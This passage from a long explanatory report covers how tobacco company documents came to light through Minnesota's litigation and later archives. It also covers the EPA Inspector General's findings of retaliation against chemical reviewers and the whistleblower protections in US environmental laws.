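Fitzpatrick could also order the release of files that an American employee might never see. Philip Morris did sensitive research at INBIFO, a laboratory in Cologne, and claimed that it did not have to produce papers held by foreign affiliates. A handwritten note from the files of Thomas Osdene, Philip Morris's former research director, included instructions to ship documents to Cologne and a promise to destroy important letters sent to his home. When asked about the note under oath, Osdene invoked his right not to incriminate himself. In March 1997 the judge ordered Philip Morris to produce its affiliates' documents.

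American Tobacco, which Brown & Williamson had bought, never fully complied with its discovery orders. Fitzpatrick fined the two companies $100,000, cancelled some of their claims of privilege and told the jurors they could assume the missing research would have hurt the companies. He fined them another $400,000 when the case settled. The fines were tiny for companies of this size, so losing the privilege claims was probably the more serious penalty.

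### Claims of lawyer-client secrecy

A company that withholds privileged papers has to list them in a log so the other side can challenge the claim of privilege. The tobacco companies listed more than 230,000 documents. R.J. Reynolds described over 6,800 of them only with phrases such as "scientific research" or "smoking and health issues".

Minnesota's lawyers argued that privilege covers legal advice, and that a company cannot make a laboratory report secret by sending it to a lawyer. They also argued that even legal advice loses its protection under the crime-fraud exception if it helped the companies deceive the public.

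Testimony helped with the first argument. R.J. Reynolds claimed privilege over more than 2,500 reports by Frank Colby, saying he had written them as a consultant to its legal department. When a lawyer asked Colby whether he had really done the analysis for the whole company, he replied that it "was channeled through the lawyers".

In spring 1997 Liggett, by far the smallest of the cigarette makers, broke with the industry by settling with Minnesota and giving up its own claims of privilege. The other companies objected to the release of about 2,400 of its papers. Defendants who share legal advice can have a joint privilege, which one of them cannot give up for the rest. Like an employee with a nondisclosure agreement, Liggett was willing to disclose, but others claimed a legal right to stop it.

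On 9 May 1997, Fitzpatrick ruled that Minnesota had shown enough evidence of crime or fraud to overcome privilege unless the companies could rebut it. He objected to companies advertising research that helped them while calling unfavourable research privileged. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents* reported that he cautioned he had not found that a crime or fraud had taken place.

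The companies wanted a separate decision on every document. Fitzpatrick calculated that this would take one person more than six years, even at five minutes each, so he adopted fourteen categories and had a special master, Mark Gehan, read samples from each. When Gehan told the companies which papers he had picked at random, they withdrew many of their claims over them. Gehan still kept those papers in his sample, because removing the weakest claims would have made the rest of the category look more deserving of secrecy than it was.

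In September 1997, Gehan recommended releasing 834 of the Liggett papers, and Fitzpatrick agreed in December. In February 1998, with the trial under way, Gehan recommended releasing about 39,000 of the other companies' documents, mostly about research and public statements on health. The companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court, which refused on 6 April to delay the release. They settled the case on 8 May.

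Those 39,000 documents were only about a sixth of what the companies had withheld, and Gehan released some categories because the papers contained no legal advice, rather than because the lawyers had taken part in a fraud. The ruling is also a weak precedent, because the Minnesota Supreme Court declined to intervene but said it was not deciding whether judging documents by category was proper.

Some of the released papers were purely scientific. In 1955 Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, compiled a report called "Lung Cancer – Smoking Studies", nine years before the US surgeon general declared that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The company logged it as confidential information to help lawyers give advice on "a smoking and health issue".

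Another paper describes an analysis of Victor DeNoble's work that Philip Morris received from its outside lawyers in July 1984. The lawyers called nicotine research "ill-advised from a litigation point of view", which supports DeNoble's memory of the reason his managers gave him. The paper also suggests that the analysis led the company to close his programme, but the laboratory had already closed in April. The lawyers may have given the same advice earlier.

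### From a settlement to a public archive

The US Department of Justice's draft *Motion of the United States for Leave to File an Amicus Brief* (1998) states that, five months after the settlement, only the parties had access to some of the Minnesota documents. The department wanted them released for health research but admitted that it could not say which ones it needed. The companies later appealed against Fitzpatrick's decision to lift his protective orders, according to Chief Judge Toussaint's opinion.

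Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, made publication of the companies' documents part of the settlement. The companies had to pay the state an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million. They also had to keep two depositories open to the public for ten years, one in Minneapolis and one in Guildford, England, for BAT's papers. In November 1998, 46 other states reached the Master Settlement Agreement, which also required the American companies to post their documents on websites. The UCSF Industry Documents Library started its tobacco archive in 2002 with 40 million pages from this process.

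The Guildford papers were harder to access. BAT was not part of the Master Settlement Agreement and did not have to build a website. In *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public*, Glantz accuses the company of spying on visiting researchers. UCSF and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine copied the collection and put it online in 2008.

The Justice Department sued the companies for racketeering in 1999, and in August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had conspired to mislead the public about smoking. MPR News' *Tobacco companies must keep turning over documents to Minnesota* (2006) reported that she also ordered them to keep supplying the Minneapolis depository. Her judgment extended their duty to publish documents from smoking lawsuits until 2021. Her order that the companies advertise the truth about smoking took much longer to carry out. Appeals delayed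 the television and newspaper advertisements until November 2017, according to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*.

When the duty ended in September 2021, the companies stopped maintaining their document websites and the Minneapolis depository closed to the public. UCSF kept the files. Glantz (2021), in *Tobacco documents*, counted 92.6 million pages in 15 million documents, and 1,033 papers, news stories, reports and books that had used them.

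The archive had grown to 103.2 million pages by November 2024 (Glantz, 2024, *UCSF adds 117k Juul documents to Truth Tobacco documents Library*) and to about 20 million documents by 2026. But nearly all the growth since 2021 comes from Juul, an e-cigarette company whose settlements with several states also required disclosure. Without Juul's 4.9 million files, the archive has stayed at about 15 million documents. The cigarette companies almost stopped supplying documents when the court order expired.

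### The two routes side by side

| | Williams's leak | Minnesota's discovery |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | An employee decides to copy papers | Somebody with a legal claim sues |
| Volume | About 4,000 pages | About 35 million pages |
| Speed | Six years from his first day at the law firm to the first news story | Nearly four years from filing to settlement |
| Cost | Little money until the company sued | Years of work by a large legal team |
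| Completeness | Two related companies; papers he chose | All the main US companies and BAT; about 190,000 documents stayed privileged |
| Who bears the risk | Williams, who faced a gag order and possible jail | Mainly the plaintiffs, who could lose the cost of the case |

Williams spent years copying papers and then tried to settle his own claim, so the leak was not especially fast. But once the copies reached reporters, the public could learn their contents within days. Minnesota's lawyers received the tobacco companies' most closely guarded documents only a month before the case ended.

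The number of pages produced is also a poor measure of their value. The companies delivered thousands of pages about tobacco beetles, and Walburn says her team copied only one or two per cent of what reached Minneapolis. This selection, the "Minnesota Select" set, went to every other state that was suing. The full collection is more useful for checking whether the lawyers chose fairly. The companies accused the lawyers of cherry-picking, but Gehan noted that they had offered nothing from their own files to show that the selection was unrepresentative.

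### Did insiders tell the lawyers what to ask for?

Insiders helped start the lawsuits of the 1990s. Ciresi and colleagues, who could have claimed more of the credit themselves, write that revelations in 1994 "ignited" the new wave. They include among these Williams's papers and information from the head of the FDA, whom Jeffrey Wigand was secretly helping. Minnesota sued about three months after the first news story on the leak, although a case this large may well have taken longer than that to prepare.

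The leak also led Brown & Williamson to release roughly 4,000 more pages to counter the bad publicity. Glantz says these pages filled gaps in the leaked documents and made the story worse for the company.

It is harder to show that insiders guided the requests for documents. Wigand reportedly helped the FDA ask for papers by name, but the main source for this is what an associate of the agency told Brenner. Robert Bilott had trouble getting DuPont's papers before he knew which chemical to ask about, which shows why such help would be valuable. In Minnesota, however, the lawyers credit the companies' own indexes with guiding their requests. Williams had worked on sorting Brown & Williamson's files, so the lawyers may have learned from his story that such indexes existed, but Ciresi and colleagues do not say so. *The move to open* describes the leaked papers as a resource for lawyers in the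 later multistate case, which is plausible but too general to show whether insiders guided the requests.

The leaked papers showed lawyers helping to suppress research, which may also have influenced the rulings on privilege. But Judge Sarokin had reached the same conclusion about the lawyers in 1992, two years before the leak, from papers the companies had to show him. The case before him then collapsed for lack of money, even though its lawyers had known what to look for.

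Earlier lawsuits seem to have failed more because of cost than because nobody knew what to request. A state could afford to keep going, and the companies could not argue that it had chosen to smoke. The states began suing in the same year that the papers leaked, so the two causes are hard to separate. The leak probably mattered most by convincing people that a long and expensive search would be worthwhile. But it could have discouraged that search if Minnesota had listened to the lawyers who thought Williams's papers were enough.

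### What the archives leave out

An archive contains only what somebody wrote down and kept. Around 1965, R.J. Reynolds told a researcher studying nitrosamines, which cause cancer, to leave his findings in his laboratory notebooks and not write a final report. Teague believed a company lawyer had advised collecting and destroying copies of his 1953 survey, though some survived. At a meeting in 1986, BAT staff discussed a "spring clean" of loose papers before lawyers reviewed the files. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* therefore treats its archival findings as a conservative account of what the companies did.

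Lawyers' claims also still keep some documents out of the archive. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* found that companies had withheld drafts of their presentations to a scientific committee on reducing tobacco's harm. The available documents showed that the companies coordinated what they told the committee, but could not prove that this coordination changed the committee's conclusions. The same caution applies to larger claims about the archive, such as that it led to an international tobacco treaty and the law that lets the FDA regulate tobacco, the two main examples in UCSF (2026). The documents gave campaigners better arguments, but many other things were happening at the time.

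The biggest gap in court-ordered discovery is companies that nobody sues successfully. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* counts only 24 cases involving Japan Tobacco by May 2008, compared with 3,329 against BAT by the end of 2007. Japan Tobacco had never lost a case or paid to settle one, and it was not part of the Master Settlement Agreement, so it never had to open its files in the same way.

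## The official investigation of retaliation against EPA chemical reviewers

The EPA's reviewers of new chemicals are supposed to identify hazards before a product goes on sale, whereas lawsuits usually expose them only after the product has harmed people. In 2021, five reviewers complained that managers had pressed them to remove hazards from their assessments and had punished them for resisting. The agency's Office of Inspector General, an internal watchdog that Congress funds separately to keep it independent, investigated the complaints for three years and found that managers had retaliated against three of the five.

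The EPA Office of Inspector General published five reports in September 2024, one per scientist, numbered 24-N-0061 to 24-N-0065 and all titled *Report of Investigation* (2024). The investigators questioned both managers and scientists and read their emails from the time, so the findings depend much less on one person's memory than the stories of Jeffrey Wigand and Kris Hansen do.

### Why a deleted hazard matters

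Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA has 90 days to decide whether a new chemical poses an unreasonable risk. A human health assessor often has little or no test data on the chemical, so the assessor uses studies of an analogue, an existing chemical with a similar structure. The assessor then chooses a "point of departure", usually the lowest dose at which the test animals showed harm. A lower dose makes the new chemical look more dangerous. The division had no written guidance on choosing an analogue, so competent scientists could disagree.

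These choices affect what workers learn about the chemicals they handle. In May 2020, according to report 0065, the office's senior science adviser helped change the points of departure in a scientist's completed assessment. As a result, a concern about reproductive toxicity was removed from the chemical's safety data sheet, which employers must make available to their staff. If the scientist was right, those workers lost a warning they had no practical way to get elsewhere.

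The reviewers were also badly overworked. Until 2016 their division fully assessed only about a fifth of new chemicals. Congress then required it to fully assess every one within the same 90-day deadline, but the division got no extra staff. Managers testified that this was not enough time. As the backlog grew, political appointees pushed to clear it, and one witness described the pressure as "pushing us like animals in a farm".

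Most of that pressure fell on the human health assessors, whose part took longest. A company could dispute a draft finding and send new information, and an average case went through two or three rounds of this. One witness said cases with fewer hazards finished sooner. An assessor who found more hazards would therefore tend to look slow, whatever the quality of the work.

### What the scientists alleged

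Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a nonprofit, filed the first complaint on behalf of four scientists on 28 June 2021, and a fifth joined at the end of August. The published reports black out their names, but PEER has identified the three whose complaints succeeded as Sarah Gallagher, Martin Phillips and William Irwin. The disputed harms included cancer and miscarriage, according to Environmental Health News' *EPA workers faced retaliation for exposing chemical safety risks*.

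Most of the disagreements were with the senior science adviser and the deputy director of the Office of Pollution Prevention and Toxics. Neither formally supervised the scientists, but both edited their assessments. One scientist testified that in December 2019 the deputy director told assessors to ignore the hazards of a cancer-causing solvent that made up much of a new chemical, then threw a stack of memos across the table.

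The most detailed dispute, in report 0061, was about arachis (peanut) oil. A scientist had classed a new chemical as toxic to reproduction, based on a study of a substance that the body turns it into. The deputy director asked why the scientist had not used a study in which animals received a similar chemical in the oil. The scientist thought that the oil and the chemical would compete for the enzymes that break them down, so the animals might not produce enough of the harmful substance for the study to reveal the danger.

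The manufacturer objected to the scientist's finding. In August 2020 the senior science adviser told the company that the EPA would remove reproductive toxicity from the hazard warning. The final assessment used the oil study. A second scientist, in report 0064, had reviewed what appears to be the same chemical and also rejected that study.

Report 0063 describes a scientist who warned in June 2020 that a proposed change would record harm to a fetus as harm to its mother. Those at a meeting apparently agreed with the scientist, but afterwards one official complained that it was "very difficult to steer the ship". The senior science adviser replied that they should let the scientist write up the assessment and "build the record" of the scientist's performance.

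The deputy director complained that the group was "trying to indict every chemical". She also wrote that failing to use her approach "could be considered insubordination", although managers confirmed that nobody had ordered the assessors to make the changes.

PEER emailed the head of the chemical safety office a copy of the complaint that named the four scientists. The next day, at the deputy director's request, the office's deputy scientific integrity official sent it to everyone it mentioned. She acknowledged in her email that the four were entitled to whistleblower protections, but she left their names in. Some recipients later sat on a panel that interviewed one of the scientists for a job.

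### The test the investigators applied

The investigators asked the same questions about each complaint:

- Had the scientist expressed a differing scientific opinion, reported wrongdoing or done something else that the rules protect?
- Had the agency taken a "personnel action", such as a rating, a reassignment or a decision about a promotion or award?
- Did the official responsible know what the scientist had done, and act soon enough afterwards for it to have been a contributing factor? Gaps of almost two years could qualify.
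- Could the agency show by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have done the same anyway?

This test favours employees because they do not have to prove that a manager meant to punish them. Once the timing looks suspicious, the agency must justify its decision to a high standard. The investigators weighed the agency's reasons, any hostility among the people involved, and how the agency had treated similar employees who had not spoken up.

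The test did not help the five scientists with their harassment claims, all of which failed. Under earlier rulings, shouting and harsh criticism usually count as personnel actions only if they amount to a significant change in someone's working conditions.

The scientists relied on the Whistleblower Protection Act and the EPA's 2012 Scientific Integrity Policy. The Act forbids retaliation against most employees of the federal executive branch for reporting wrongdoing or a substantial and specific danger to public health, filing a grievance, or giving information to an inspector general. Private-sector workers need other laws. The policy extends the Act's protections to employees who express a differing scientific opinion.

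The investigators treated the arguments over hazards as scientific opinions. They did not analyse whether the Act itself would have protected any of them as warnings about a substantial and specific danger. Nor did they assess whether the EPA had the authority to extend the Act through a policy. Most of their findings therefore rest on that policy, which is easier to change than a statute.

### What they found

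| Report | Actions alleged | Counted as personnel actions | Retaliation found | Retaliation not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0061 | 7 | 5 | Lower rating for new-chemicals work (Act and policy); reassignment (policy) | Rejection for three posts |
| 0062 | 8 | 6 | None | Two ratings, refused leave, rejection for a temporary post, two actions blacked out in the published version |
| 0063 | 6 | 3 | Lower rating; withheld award (both policy) | Rejection for a post |
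| 0064 | 3 | 1 | None | Delayed promotion |
| 0065 | 4 | 3 | Lower rating (policy) | Reassignment; rejection for a post |

The investigators upheld five of the 28 allegations. The clearest cases involved performance ratings, because supervisors had cited scientific disagreements in writing as a reason for delays. In report 0065, the supervisor testified that the scientist's work had become slower but not worse. The supervisor had not tracked how many cases were late or why, and said the rating might have been different if someone had explained that scientific disagreements should not count.

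The supervisor in report 0063 thought the scientist was on the border between two ratings, but did not expect senior managers to support the higher one. The deputy director and another manager had asked the supervisor to find out whether they could demote the scientist. The scientist was also one of only five employees, in an office of 101, who were eligible for a larger cash award or time off but received neither.

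Only report 0061 describes a breach of the Act itself. The scientist in that case had complained of harassment in 2019 and 2020, and the Act protects such complaints. The supervisor responded to one complaint by calling the scientist "unhinged" and later cut the scientist's rating for new-chemicals work by two levels.

The findings on two reassignments depended largely on whether records showed another reason for the move. In May 2020 the senior science adviser emailed an objection to plans that would have kept several of the outspoken assessors together. A manager had assigned the scientist in report 0061 to the new-chemicals division the day before, and changed the plan because of the email. The agency had little other reason for the move, so the investigators found retaliation. They did not find it in the reassignment of the scientist in report 0065, although the adviser was just as hostile.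 The agency had hired that scientist for other work, and emails from January 2020 showed that the supervisor already planned a return to it. The scientist had also thanked the supervisor for the change.

The scientists' claims of retaliation were least successful when they involved job applications. Human resources staff had screened out three of the scientists for incomplete or inadequate paperwork, and testified that they had never heard of the applicants. In the other cases, the investigators accepted that the successful candidates had stronger leadership experience or skills.

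In report 0062, the agency had a long record of the scientist missing deadlines. The supervisor had assigned two memos in June 2020, excused the scientist from some meetings and approved extra hours. Two months and more than 180 working hours later, neither memo was finished. The scientist blamed circumstances beyond their control. Other work was late even where there was no scientific disagreement, and colleagues described the scientist's messages as bullying. The investigators found some hostility towards the scientist's opinions and complaints, but judged the agency's reasons stronger.

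The decision in report 0064 is harder to accept. Managers delayed a promotion from November 2020 to August 2021 because of the scientist's writing. The manager who made the decision had never withheld a promotion of this kind. The main example of poor writing was a memo defending the disputed hazard finding, and one manager testified that without the memo the problem might have gone unnoticed. The investigators called the agency's support for the delay "mixed", which is an odd basis for a "clear and convincing" conclusion. In the agency's favour, the supervisor had agreed with the memo and helped strengthen it, and other managers had also found mistakes.

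### The managers' side

Managers could respond before the office published its findings. One supervisor, whose reply appears in reports 0061 and 0065, said the ratings reflected overall performance, including meeting deadlines set by law. The supervisor had raised part of one rating after the scientist objected, and offered this as evidence of fairness. The supervisor also pointed out that the EPA did not publish guidance on differing scientific opinions until October 2020. By then the scientists had heard their ratings, though they did not receive them in writing until November.

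Supervisors could fairly complain that they got little help with a deadline that almost nobody thought they could meet. That complaint is a weaker defence of the ratings, because the policy had protected dissent since 2012.

The manager who reassigned the scientist in report 0061 denied any retaliatory motive. The manager was new to the role, had met the scientist once, and lacked the technical knowledge to judge the disputes. The manager had therefore relied on the senior science adviser, who testified that the assessors engaged in "group think" and that the scientist's work lacked explanations and needed extensive revision. The deputy director declined to be interviewed. The investigators amended parts of the reports after reading the replies but kept their conclusions.

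### Who was right about the chemicals

The investigators only had to establish that the disagreements were about scientific data, not whether the scientists were right about the hazards. They did not decide, for example, whether the oil study hid a danger to reproduction or was the best evidence available. Retaliation against an employee can be illegal even if the employee is wrong about the chemical.

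A separate 2023 report by the Inspector General gives some support to the scientists' wider concern. According to PEER, it concluded that the EPA lacked "reasonable assurance" that its reviews properly addressed the risks of new chemicals. PEER adds that the agency had not barred a single chemical in 3,830 reviews. However, the EPA also regulates new chemicals through consent orders, so a chemical that it allowed onto the market may still have been restricted.

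### What was supposed to happen next

If an inspector general finds that a supervisor has broken the Whistleblower Protection Act, the head of the agency "shall propose" suspending that supervisor for at least three days, but the law does not require the suspension itself. The Scientific Integrity Policy does not specify whether the same rule applies to a supervisor who breaks only the policy. Of the five allegations that the investigators upheld, only the one about the rating in report 0061 clearly triggered the requirement.

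The office's recommendations were cautious. It told the EPA administrator to "take" appropriate corrective action in report 0061, but only to "consider" it in the other two successful cases. It did not recommend reopening any chemical assessment.

Michal Freedhoff, who by then ran the chemical safety office, promised managers refresher training on scientific integrity and the Act, according to Truthout's *EPA Scientists Pressured to Downplay Harms From Chemicals During Trump Admin*. She said her office was reviewing the reports to see whether it needed to do more. The EPA blamed "intense pressure" from political leaders in the previous administration, which the investigators had also found, but career managers wrote the ratings.

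Discipline was therefore still undecided more than three years after the first complaint and four months before the administration changed again. One of the five scientists had resigned by then.

Inspector General Sean O'Donnell told lawmakers that his office had not substantiated any direct retaliation after 2020, according to Federal News Network's *EPA scientists retaliated against over chemical safety disagreements, watchdog finds*. That finding covers only five complainants, though it might mean that conditions had improved. PEER's Kyla Bennett, who represented them, said in E&E News' *Watchdog slams EPA for retaliation on chemical reviews* that scientific integrity "has not gotten better". O'Donnell also complained that the EPA was still resisting a change that would require it to promptly report political interference by senior officials to his office.

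## What United States environmental laws promise employees who report hazards

The EPA's chemical reviewers worked under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which bans retaliation. The ban could not help them because it does not apply to federal employers, according to the *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Whistleblower Protection Provisions of Six Environmental Statutes* (2021) from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the Labor Department that investigates these complaints. It does apply to private companies such as 3M and DuPont. Five other environmental laws and a nuclear law have similar protections. These laws offer a dismissed employee reinstatement, lost pay and damages, but all except the nuclear law require a complaint within 30 days.

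### Laws older than the tobacco disclosures

Congress passed all seven provisions before Jeffrey Wigand's case. The newest was already twelve years old when Brown & Williamson dismissed him in March 1993.

| Law | Date of the provision | What its text protects |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act | October 1972 | Starting a proceeding under the law, or testifying in one |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | 1974 | The same, plus other action to carry out the law's purposes |
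| Toxic Substances Control Act | October 1976 | As for drinking water |
| Solid Waste Disposal Act | 1976 | As for clean water |
| Clean Air Act | August 1977 | As for drinking water |
| Energy Reorganization Act (nuclear) | 1978, strengthened in 1992 | As for drinking water; since 1992, also telling the employer, refusing illegal work and testifying to Congress |
| Superfund law (toxic waste sites) | December 1980 | As for clean water, plus giving information to a state or the federal government |

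Congress modelled these protections on labour law. In *Passaic Valley Sewerage Commissioners v. United States Department of Labor* (1993), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit quoted a 1978 Senate report that traces the provisions to the law on union organising and a safety law for coal miners. Officials who enforce such laws depend on workers to tell them about violations, and will hear much less if employers can dismiss workers for reporting them.

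In 1972 Congress also seems to have worried that companies would threaten job cuts to fight pollution limits. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Federal Water Pollution Control Act* shows that the House added a requirement that the EPA investigate plant closures and layoffs that employers threatened because of the new rules. That requirement is in the same section as the ban on retaliation.

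The U.S. Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act* (1992) describes how Congress responded to three specific problems when it changed the nuclear law in October 1992. An appeals court had ruled that the law did not protect employees who complained only to their employer. A judge had dismissed a case about safety at the Hanford nuclear site because the employee worked for a private contractor. Carolyn Larry, an employee of Detroit Edison, had waited almost five years for the Labor Secretary to act on a judge's decision in her case. Congress did not make the same changes to the environmental laws.

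### Which reports count

These laws can protect an employee who reports a violation and turns out to be wrong, as long as the employee actually believed there was one and a reasonable person with the same training could have believed it too. Experts therefore have a harder time than other staff getting protection for a mistaken report. OSHA gives the example of a chemical company employee who tells the EPA that the company is underreporting its chemical production. The law exempts some uses from reporting, so she may be wrong, but it still protects her if someone in her position could reasonably have made the same error. A vague feeling that the company might be harming the environment is not enough.

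The concern must also involve the public or the environment. A chemist who reports only that fumes are making colleagues ill must rely on the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which also has a 30-day deadline. If the fumes might be escaping outdoors, the Clean Air Act may protect the same complaint.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the environmental laws protect employees who tell only their employer. Kris Hansen, Richard Purdy and Glenn Evers all first raised their concerns with managers, as most employees probably would, but the Clean Water Act refers only to people who start a "proceeding" or testify in one.

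Joseph Guttman ran the laboratory at a New Jersey sewage authority. From 1981 he complained repeatedly in writing that the authority's system for checking industrial customers' waste was unreliable and broke the Clean Water Act. The authority's lawyers disagreed. He also threw away many of the samples he considered poor, which his supervisor saw as sabotage. In November 1984 the authority eliminated his job in a reorganisation, and he was the only department head who lost his position. A Labor Department judge rejected his claim because he had complained only internally, but the Labor Secretary overruled the judge.

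The Third Circuit upheld the Secretary's decision in April 1993. The court reasoned that the law would be "largely hollow" if it protected employees only once they had formally complained to an outside agency. Internal complaints also give managers a chance to fix a problem or explain why there isn't one. The authority's own lawyer had testified that Guttman's complaints "probably had a connection" to his layoff.

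The Fifth Circuit had taken the opposite view in *Brown & Root v. Donovan* (1984), the nuclear case that Congress later overrode. It read "proceeding" to mean a formal legal step, and feared that a broader reading would make the Labor Department the judge of ordinary disputes between managers and staff. The Fifth Circuit covers Texas and Louisiana, where much of the American chemical industry is based, so its view matters more to chemical workers than most other circuits' views do.

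The Labor Department's current rules, in eCFR's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Employee Protection Provisions*, protect internal complaints under all seven laws. For the six environmental laws, however, this protection is only the Secretary's interpretation, according to the rules. The Third Circuit deferred to that interpretation under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court abolished the doctrine on 28 June 2024, as K&L Gates' *Loper Bright's Potential Effect on Federal Labor and Employment Law* (2024) explains. Employers may now challenge protection for internal complaints under the workplace safety law, according to Morgan Lewis' *Practical Guidance on Labor and Employment Issues in a Post Chevron World* (2024). They could make much the same argument about the environmental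 laws.

They would not necessarily win. The Supreme Court said its decision did not by itself overturn earlier rulings based on *Chevron*, and the Third Circuit had also written that the Clean Water Act's purpose and history could "even necessitate" protecting internal complaints. But an employee in a part of the country without a settled ruling is safer telling the EPA as well as a manager.

### What the employee has to prove

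A claim has four parts:

- The employee made a protected report or took some other protected action.
- The employer knew about it or suspected it.
- The employer did something to the employee that might discourage a reasonable person from reporting, such as dismissing, demoting or blacklisting them.
- The report was part of the reason.

The second requirement makes retaliation harder to prove for people who report anonymously, although secrecy can also prevent retaliation. In the U.S. Department of Labor's *Stultz v. Buckley Oil Co* (1995), an employee who had reported his company to the EPA lost partly because the people who ended his employment did not know about the reports. They knew about his internal complaints, but after he made those, the company had kept him on as a consultant, in part to fix the problems he had raised.

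An employee can begin to show the fourth part through timing, for example if the dismissal came shortly after the report. Under the six environmental laws, the employee must eventually prove that the report was a motivating factor. The employer can still win by showing that it would more likely than not have done the same thing without the report. The nuclear law uses a test that is easier for employees, with the same "contributing factor" and "clear and convincing" standards that the Inspector General applied to the EPA scientists' complaints.

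Suppose a chemist proves that her report helped cause her dismissal, but the judge thinks there was a 60 per cent chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway for missing deadlines. She loses under the Toxic Substances Control Act but would probably win under the nuclear law, which requires the company to show clear and convincing evidence. Courts don't attach an exact figure to that phrase, but 60 per cent is well short of it.

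The 1992 changes also included two concessions to nuclear employers. OSHA must dismiss a complaint that doesn't make a basic case for all four parts, and it must stop investigating if the employer can meet the higher standard at the outset. Supporters wanted these provisions to reduce frivolous claims.

### From complaint to appeal

Under the environmental laws, a case can go through five stages:

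1. The employee complains to OSHA within 30 days. A phone call is enough, in any language, and someone else can make the complaint for them.
2. OSHA tells the employer, which has 20 days to respond. OSHA is supposed to issue its findings within 30 days of the complaint.
3. Either side has 30 days to object. An objection suspends any order OSHA has made, and an administrative law judge, who works for the Labor Department, hears the whole case afresh.
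4. The losing side has 10 business days to ask the department's Administrative Review Board to consider the case.
5. After the board's decision, the losing side can go to a federal appeals court. It has 60 days under the toxic substances, air and drinking water laws, 90 under the solid waste law and 120 under the Clean Water Act. Superfund cases go to a federal district court.

The board is supposed to issue its decision within 90 days of the original complaint. OSHA's investigation and the period for objections can take 60 of those days, leaving a month for a hearing, a judge's decision and an appeal. The department could almost never meet that deadline when both sides seriously contested a case.

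Guttman's case took more than eight years. The department's judge ruled against him in April 1985, and the Secretary did not reverse that decision until March 1992. According to the Third Circuit, the Secretary could still decide the case after missing the deadline because the law set no penalty for delay. After those years without the job, Guttman won reinstatement and back pay with interest.

A nuclear worker who has waited a year without a final decision can have a federal district court hear the case from the beginning, unless the worker's bad faith caused the delay. The environmental laws don't give workers this option. An appeals court can review the department's final decision, but it doesn't hold a new trial and mainly considers whether a reasonable person could have reached the same findings.

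An employee who wins is entitled to reinstatement, back pay, compensation for other losses and legal costs. OSHA's *Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* reproduces a section that also allows exemplary damages, which punish the employer. The drinking water law also allows them. Chemical workers therefore have one advantage over nuclear workers, whose law does not list exemplary damages among the remedies the Secretary can order.

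| | Six environmental laws | Nuclear law |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to complain | 30 days | 180 days |
| What the employee must prove about cause | Motivating factor | Contributing factor |
| Employer's defence | More likely than not, it would have done the same | Clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same |
| New case in a federal trial court | No | Yes, after a year without a final decision |
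| Judge's order to reinstate, if the board takes an appeal | Suspended | Normally takes effect at once |
| Damages | Compensatory; also exemplary under the toxic substances and drinking water laws | Compensatory |
| Complaints made only to the employer | Protected by the Labor Department's interpretation, which the Fifth Circuit has rejected | Protected by the statute |

Some laws also provide for compensatory damages more clearly than others. The Toxic Substances Control Act lists them explicitly. The Superfund provision, in OSHA's *Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act*, mentions reinstatement "with compensation" but leaves other remedies to the Labor Secretary. The Labor Department's rules resolve this difference by allowing compensatory damages under every law.

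The U.S. Department of Labor must approve settlements under the nuclear, clean air, drinking water and toxic substances laws. In *Macktal v. Brown & Root* (1993), the Secretary of Labor rejected a nuclear worker's settlement and sent the case back. Under the other three laws, the department only encourages the parties to submit their agreement.

### A chemist who sees a lawyer too late

Suppose a company dismisses a chemist on 1 March because she told the EPA about an unfavourable toxicity test. She first sees a lawyer on 10 April.

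The 30 days start when the company has decided to dismiss her and told her so. Her deadline to complain under the Toxic Substances Control Act is 31 March, so she is ten days late. If the company had told her in January that her job would end on 1 March, the deadline would have passed before she stopped working. An engineer dismissed from a nuclear plant on the same day would have until 28 August.

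The chemist's lawyer could ask OSHA to extend the deadline, but the agency does so only in limited circumstances, and ignorance of the law does not normally qualify. Any new act of retaliation would start its own 30-day period. If the company gave her a vindictive reference on 20 April, she would have until 20 May to complain about it, but she still could not recover her job. She might also have a claim under state law.

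She could have saved her claim by phoning OSHA in March, without a lawyer, but only if she knew she could. Nuclear employers must post a notice explaining the law, and if they don't, the 180-day limit usually does not count against an employee who was unaware of it. The department's rules have no equivalent for chemical companies. Someone who has just lost their job could easily spend a month negotiating severance or looking for work.

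### How Wigand would have fared

Wigand objected to coumarin in a memo before Brown & Williamson dismissed him. The Labor Department would probably have accepted this internal complaint as a protected kind of report, but its subject was a problem because the Toxic Substances Control Act excludes "tobacco or any tobacco product" from its definition of a chemical substance (U.S. Code, *Control of Toxic Substances*).

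Because coumarin is a flavouring rather than tobacco, a resourceful lawyer could have argued that the law covered it when it arrived at the factory. But Wigand was worried about people smoking the finished pipe tobacco, which the law clearly excludes. The other environmental laws deal with outdoor air, water and waste, and his memo was about none of these.

Even if the company had made a product the law covered, Wigand would have needed to complain by 23 April 1993. He did not start helping the government until 1994, and the company could not have dismissed him for something he had not yet done. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* (2015) includes a 1994 case in which the Secretary applied this rule to a nuclear worker. So Wigand would have had to rely on the memo and his earlier arguments with Thomas Sandefur. The company would have answered with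 the bad appraisals from his last year, and under the environmental laws it would have needed only to show that its explanation was more likely than not to be true.

Brown & Williamson sued him twice after he had left the company. The first lawsuit, in 1993, was over his remarks about severance terms, which were not a report of a hazard. The second, filed on 21 November 1995, was partly about what he had disclosed. If the environmental laws had covered tobacco, he would have had until 21 December to complain that the second lawsuit was retaliation.

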